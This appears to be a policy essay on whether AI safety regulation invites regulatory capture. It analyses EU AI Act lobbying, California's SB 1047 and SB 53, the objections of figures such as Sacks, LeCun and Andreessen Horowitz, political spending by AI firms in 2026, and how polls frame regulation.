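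The best-documented example of lobbying that weakened a rule is the European Union's AI Act. In 2023, while governments and the European Parliament were negotiating its final form, Cédric O lobbied for a provision that would exempt the French AI company Mistral from some requirements. O had been France's minister for digital affairs before becoming a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues also described attempts to widen the exemption for open models and to raise the computation threshold for advanced models.

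Intent and action are therefore much clearer than in California. Policy shifted only partly, because the final law's exemption for open models does not cover the most powerful ones. France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, but their proposal failed.

Cause is harder to prove, because the French government wanted a strong national AI company and might have taken the same position without any lobbying. The public interest is also unclear. The Act aims both to encourage the use of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and an exemption for open models may serve the first aim at the expense of the second. So the case for corrosive capture is stronger than the case for exclusion in California, but neither meets Carpenter's standard.

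Mistral was also a challenger, many times smaller than Google or OpenAI. If its lobbying did weaken the law, that may have increased competition. Corrosive capture harms safety when the rule would have worked, but it does not always help the largest companies.

### What follows for the two objections

Research on regulatory capture gives people who fear concentrated power good reason to ask who wrote a rule and who will enforce it. It does not justify presuming that AI safety rules will keep competitors out, because companies have more often tried to weaken such rules. The AI studies, despite their flaws, found the same. Critics therefore need to base their case on the terms of a particular rule. Licensing is more concerning than disclosure because the power to refuse permission is very valuable to any company that can influence it.

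Suspicion of capture should also extend to decisions not to regulate. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any rules meant to restrain them, and would rather rely on the courts, which are harder to lobby than agencies. But companies powerful enough to shape the rules may also be able to persuade a legislature not to pass any.

An accusation of capture can itself serve a commercial interest. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make it, and cite Laura Adler's 2021 study of the taxi trade in Boston. The argument that taxi companies had captured their regulators helped to justify deregulating rides for hire there, which suited Uber. The accusation may still have been true in Boston, and it may be true in AI. A company's interest in making the accusation doesn't refute it, just as Anthropic's interest in a safety law doesn't refute the case for that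 law.

On the objection from lack of need, research on regulatory capture provides no evidence about how large the danger is or how much existing law covers. A company that stands to profit from a warning about biological weapons may be exaggerating, but the only way to find out is to examine the evidence about those weapons.

Research on capture does bear on whether a rule would work. Corrosive capture can leave a rule that costs money and prevents little, as critics of AI regulation predict, but repeal is often not the best response. In the strong-capture example above, the weakened rule does $0.2 billion of net harm a year. Abolishing it would save that amount, while restoring it to its original strength would produce a net benefit of $0.3 billion, an improvement of $0.5 billion. Whether restoring it is realistic depends on whether legislators can protect the rule from the pressure that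 weakened it.

### Remedies

Moss and Carpenter think many American agencies already resist capture fairly well, thanks to the courts, the press and the public comment process. They and their contributors suggest further protections. Congress could divide responsibility among several regulators, so that a company has to influence all of them. Agencies could appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, consult independent experts, and fund consumer representatives. The White House office that reviews major regulations could also review an agency's failure to act. This proposal targets corrosive capture, since inaction normally escapes review.

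To prevent capture in AI regulation, Wei and colleagues emphasize expertise most. An agency with its own engineers can check what companies tell it, and universities with their own computing power depend less on the companies they study. Wei and colleagues also recommend stricter limits on officials who leave for industry jobs, though a government that enforces these too strictly may be unable to hire anyone who understands frontier models. Most of the experts they interviewed doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough, and many saw no good remedy for cultural capture.

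If several private bodies competed to oversee developers, as Ball proposes, a developer that influenced one would not necessarily influence the others. Hadfield and Clark's proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) has a similar advantage, since a government might need to watch only five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. But they admit that it adds a new place for capture. A private regulator gets its revenue from the companies it oversees, and may cooperate with them to cheat on the government's goals.

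A safeguard against one kind of capture can leave a law open to the other. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. A large company therefore could not persuade them to extend the heavier duties to its smaller rivals, but it could persuade them to raise a threshold until it was exempt itself. Congress could guard against this by requiring officials to publish their reasons for any increase and letting an outside party challenge it in court.

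## Which objection do the opponents hold?

People who oppose a rule often give several reasons at once and may care about only one of them. One way to find out which is to ask what would win them over:

1. The exemption test: would they still object if the rule spared every small developer?
2. The danger test: would they still object if they accepted that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm?
3. The consistency test: do they support other measures against concentrated power, such as antitrust enforcement?

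In the simple accounting, exempting small developers removes most of the loss of competition, *L*, and accepting that the danger is real raises the expected harm, *pD*. An opponent who still objects after both changes must have another reason, such as a belief that existing law is enough, that the rule would not work, or that any delay helps China.

The tests can mislead. An exemption protects competition in the market, but it doesn't address the fear that a few companies will write national policy or that officials will favour their friends. A libertarian can sincerely fear monopoly and still oppose antitrust law because they believe governments create most monopolies. Many people also hold both objections, and their public statements may be tactical.

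The motive for making an argument doesn't show whether the argument is true. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, says that the leading American companies fear their competitors and would love protection from China. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic cannot afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Even if both are right about what Anthropic wants, Amodei could still be right about the danger.

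### Trump, Vance and Sacks

President Trump's objection has little to do with competition among AI companies. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said "we can put guardrails", without naming any. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

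Trump's objection is a version of the claim that existing law is enough, except that it relies on the president's powers instead of courts and agencies. The argument works only if every future president uses those powers well. It also puts control of AI in one office, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of concentrated power. Exempting small developers would not address his objection, because he did not complain about their treatment.

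Vice President JD Vance was more suspicious of the companies. Boak quotes him as saying he felt "a little bit weird" about so many of them "begging the government to regulate them", which reminded him of a Trojan horse. Vance did not say what hidden motive he suspected. The remark could be about entrenchment, but he also told Americans not to be scared of anything, and he wanted to regulate AI "smartly" because of the race with China.

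David Sacks raises both objections. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", a line that an opinion article in the Washington Examiner repeats with approval. "Regulatory capture" is a claim about competition, and "fearmongering" implies that the fear is exaggerated. He made the second claim directly in September 2026, when he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

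He does fairly well on the exemption test. He said that parts of Anthropic's draft bill might be reasonable for true frontier companies. In a Bloomberg interview described in 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he also accepted transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors had no ties to any AI company. His hostility to California's SB 53 in 2025 is harder to explain, because that law is mainly about transparency and spares most small companies. He may have changed his mind since then, or objected mostly to states making the rules.

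On consistency, Sacks told Bloomberg that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly. He agreed with Lina Khan that AI companies should be liable for unsafe products, and he rejected an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin reports. He also defended open-weight models against a plan to label Chinese ones as tainted by intellectual property theft. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he pointed out that the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

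He told the companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". But if they made such an agreement, they would need the antitrust waiver he opposes, and a company that slowed down alone could lose its lead.

### Investors and advocacy groups

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups and in OpenAI, has also used both objections since 2023. That year its co-founder Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" and used Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to warn that big AI companies wanted a government-protected cartel.

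The firm's record on concentration is mixed. It supports open-weight models and has asked for public computing power and data that start-ups could use. But in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz complained that regulators were stopping big companies from buying start-ups. Blocking those purchases is one of the main ways antitrust law keeps big companies from absorbing future rivals. It also costs venture capitalists money, since they often profit by selling start-ups to large companies.

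Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is an unusual opponent because he has invested in Anthropic. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He objected in particular that people close to the two companies fund outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. He also said that "safety is a real thing", so his objection does not seem to depend on the danger being small.

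If the rules entrenched Anthropic, Lonsdale's shares would probably gain value, so in this respect he is arguing against his own interest. His other investments may give him the opposite incentive. An exemption for small developers would not satisfy him, because he worries about who influences the government.

Americans for Prosperity argued in 2023, soon after Altman's testimony, that Congress should let agencies enforce existing laws before adding more. It noted that the Justice Department, the FTC and two other agencies had just promised to enforce their laws against AI companies. It also argued that compliance costs keep out newcomers and that a licence for AI would be a "backhanded attempt to license speech".

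An exemption for small developers would not answer this objection, because Americans for Prosperity expects start-ups to stay small to keep the exemption. The group also campaigned against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill that would have stopped the largest internet platforms from favouring their own products. This is consistent with its distrust of government, but its worry about consolidation never leads it to support a new rule.

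Timothy Carney is also suspicious of large companies, but he came to that view differently. He describes big business as "the father of the regulations", a complaint that would still apply if small companies were exempt and the danger were real. He has spent much of his career attacking government favours to large companies, including the export loans that helped Boeing. That is good evidence that he dislikes corporate privilege in general and did so before Anthropic asked for rules.

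Other opponents have not addressed the exemptions already proposed. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the adviser Eric Miller says that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not handle the compliance work. Miller compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers. Miller does not mention that Anthropic's June plan would have exempted nearly any ten-person start-up.

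Miller's point about open-weight models is stronger. If testing kept those models off the market, small companies that build on them might have to buy access from Anthropic or a similar company, even though the rule exempted those companies. He also opposes export controls on chips because he thinks they pushed China to build its own industry, an argument unrelated to concentration in the United States.

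### Researchers

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has argued for longer than most that safety fears would concentrate control of AI. In October 2023 he warned other researchers that if their campaign succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". A year later he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude for espionage, he replied that people were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence".

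An exemption for open-weight models would test LeCun's objection better than an exemption for small developers. Meta was far too large to qualify as a small developer, so its open-weight Llama models would still have been covered. He would probably find a rule that exempted open-weight models much easier to accept. He also prefers rules on the uses of AI to rules on research. He rejects the danger so firmly that it is hard to know what he would support if he came to believe in it.

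Narayanan and Kapoor are easier to classify because they give two independent reasons for opposing licences. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argue that governments could not enforce licensing for long, and that it would concentrate the market. They accept that AI has risks but think concentration makes some of them worse, so greater danger can strengthen their case against licences.

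Some of the risks Narayanan and Kapoor list are political. If most people use a few companies' models, those companies can decide what counts as acceptable speech and influence opinions on a huge scale. A licence would also let the companies dismiss critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology. To avoid these risks, Narayanan and Kapoor want universities, companies and non-profit groups to build and evaluate advanced models.

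The economist Noah Smith objected from lack of need and had almost no worry about competition. In Noahpinion's *How I would regulate AI*, he doubted that bills like SB 1047 would slow innovation much or do much about real risks. He argued that nobody could tell in advance what a model might do, so companies would make empty claims of complete safety that nobody could check. Better tests, rather than a higher threshold, should therefore change his mind.

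### Critics who want stronger rules

Some of the people most worried about concentrated power want more regulation. Hanley and Rao, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, easily pass the consistency test because they want to keep competition law in force until the government takes over. Noah calls Trump "a fool" for rejecting regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf wants regulators who can impose real penalties instead of evaluators invited by the companies.

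Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute criticised coverage thresholds from the opposite side in 2023. She observed in the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that OpenAI always asked for rules on future models or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Supporters defend thresholds as protection for small companies, but West saw that they could also protect the largest ones. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations somewhat strengthens her point.

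The table sets out how each person or group does on the tests. "Stays" means that the objection would probably survive.

| Who | Small developers exempt | Danger granted | Other measures against concentration | New binding rules wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Stays | Unclear | Administration criticised the antitrust exemption | Few, if any |
| Sacks | Shrinks | Shrinks, but he also relies on liability law | Keep antitrust law, protect open weights | Some disclosure and audits |
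| Andreessen Horowitz | Stays | Unclear | Open weights, public computing; wants fewer blocked mergers | Mainly on uses of AI |
| Lonsdale | Stays | Stays | Unclear | Unclear |
| Americans for Prosperity | Stays | Probably stays | Opposes stronger antitrust law | None |
| Carney | Stays | Stays | Fewer government favours to big companies | Unclear |
| LeCun | Stays, unless open weights are exempt | Unclear | Open weights | On uses, not research |
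| Narayanan and Kapoor | Stays, against licences | Stays, against licences | Wider development and evaluation | Disclosure, incident reports |
| Hanley and Rao | Stays, against a private pact | Stays, against a private pact | Antitrust enforcement | Yes |
| Noah | Stays, against rules the companies write | Stays | Government control of the rules | Yes |
| Karpf | Stays, against company-led pacing | Stays | Regulators with penalties | Yes |

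Few of these objections would disappear if a rule spared small developers. The opponents' fear of concentration can still be sincere, because several of them worry mainly about political influence or open-weight models. But raising a threshold will win over fewer opponents than supporters of regulation might expect. Supporters would do better to show that someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rule.

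### What happened when California tried again

California considered a demanding bill in 2024 and a lighter one in 2025, which makes it a rough natural experiment. Legislators softened the 2024 bill, SB 1047, before the veto by adding a cost threshold, dropping a planned state agency, and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. SB 53 then replaced most of the remaining duties with disclosure requirements.

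| Who | SB 1047 | Main stated reason | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Rules were too prescriptive before any harm | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Congress should set the rules | Did not campaign against it; welcomed its route to federal alignment |
| Meta | Opposed | Liability would deter open releases | Called it a positive step |
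| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Harm to start-ups and open models | Still critical |
| Dean Ball | Opposed | It regulated models instead of uses | Praised its restraint |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Costs and unclear duties | Opposed |
| Governor Newsom | Vetoed | It ignored smaller models that might be dangerous | Signed |

Meta and OpenAI were far above any threshold that legislators considered, so raising it could not have helped them directly. If the text of the bill changed their attitude, the lighter duties must have been the reason. That suggests their own compliance costs and legal risks mattered more to them than the fate of start-ups. They may also have had a political motive. By 2025 the companies were hoping for a federal law that would override the states, and a mild California law was an acceptable model for one.

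Andreessen Horowitz did not drop its objections, although the start-ups it invests in had the most to gain from the higher threshold. After Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, credited the law with considering start-ups but still argued that regulating how companies develop AI would squeeze start-ups out and entrench the biggest players. Two of the firm's policy staff had also argued that many state AI bills might violate the Constitution's limits on state control of interstate commerce, an objection that a threshold does not address.

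The firm could have meant that any state law sets a precedent for tougher ones. That worry is reasonable, since legislators can lower a threshold later, but it is a prediction about future laws, and the cost of SB 53 itself gives it little support.

Newsom's reason for the veto was almost the reverse of the objection from concentration. He wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on large developers, so his stated reason does not explain why he changed his mind. The new law's lighter duties explain it better. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet complained similarly that SB 53 focused on large developers and left out others whose models could be just as dangerous. They could hardly have wanted start-ups to bear more duties, so this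 looks like an argument of convenience.

Ball's change of position was consistent with his arguments. He had criticised SB 1047 in detail, and he acknowledged that the new bill dealt with much of that criticism. A commentary published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that Ball and two other critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act had made reasonable complaints that did not justify rejecting the bills. According to the commentary, the likely result when such a bill fails is a worse law or none. In California, a milder law followed the veto of SB 1047. Whether it was better or worse depends on how much one values the duties that legislators dropped.

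### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and incumbent AI companies funded both sides. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws, announced more than $100 million in commitments in August 2025. Its founding backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Lonsdale, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Federal filings for 2025 show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave it $25 million, and that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave at least as much.

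Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it. Unlike a super PAC, the group does not have to name its donors, so the public knows about this gift because Anthropic disclosed it. Official filings therefore do not show all the money on either side.

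The two camps spent against each other in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By 17 June, OpenAI's backers had spent $7.6 million against him and Anthropic had spent $10 million to help him, according to headlines in Fortune. Nine days later, the magazine put total spending in the "proxy war" at $27 million and reported that the winner had told both companies to get lost.

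Meta has been spending separately. *The New York Times* reported in February that the company planned to put $65 million into state races to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Mark Zuckerberg stayed out of the plan to slow down, citing liability and competition. Large companies are therefore divided on pacing as well as on state laws.

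This division counts against the claim that safety rules simply protect incumbents. If OpenAI's president and Meta expected state laws to shut out their challengers, they would have little reason to fund campaigns against those laws. They may expect the rules to help Anthropic at their expense, which would fit the idea of raising rivals' costs. Or they may expect the rules to cost every leading company money, as the entry model predicts for cheap rules at the frontier.

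The spending is also relevant to the exemption test. The RAISE Act exempts most start-ups, so they would gain nothing under that law from the defeat of Bores, its sponsor. Leading the Future said that laws like his would hold back American leadership in AI, which is closer to the argument about China. Some of its advertisements left out AI safety and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a company co-founded by Lonsdale that supplies software to the immigration authorities.

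Lonsdale complains that people close to AI companies fund political groups, but he and OpenAI's president helped to start one of the largest such groups. His fear of an oligopoly could still be correct, but his own involvement suggests that limits on political spending by AI companies would address his concern better than opposing safety rules does. Such limits would face serious constitutional obstacles in the United States.

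### What polls ask

Superville and Tang report that Americans of both parties are increasingly alarmed by data centres' effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

That question does not cover people's reasons. Someone who fears that the government will go too far might be thinking of start-ups, free speech, China or taxes. Supporters' reasons for wanting regulation also vary. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. A voter can therefore share Karpf's view that AI needs rules and that its leading companies should not write them.

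The polls on SB 1047 show how much the wording matters. Three surveys by the AI Policy Institute found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. A survey by the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed state bureaucrats, although the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chamber also warned that companies and jobs might leave the state. The result suggests that the objection from concentration can persuade voters, but the question combined so many claims that nobody can tell which one persuaded them.

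A better poll would apply the tests directly. Suppose 30% of respondents oppose a testing law. The pollster could ask a second random group about the same law with an exemption for every company below $500 million in revenue. If opposition fell to 18%, about two fifths of it would depend on how the law treats smaller companies. A third group could read the original question together with evidence of a serious danger. This method would show why people object without relying on them to explain their own motives.

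### Distrust of Anthropic

Distrust of Anthropic is a poor guide to which objection someone holds. A safety researcher may distrust the company because they think it takes too much risk. An accelerationist, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, may see it as a hypocrite for racing ahead while calling for rules, or as an incumbent seeking protection from competitors. Both could sign a statement calling Anthropic unsafe yet disagree about whether AI needs new rules.

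Someone who thinks Anthropic is unsafe might support a bill requiring government licences for frontier models, while someone who thinks Anthropic is seeking a monopoly might oppose the same bill. The exemption and danger tests would quickly distinguish these two people, but only if someone asked them about a particular bill.
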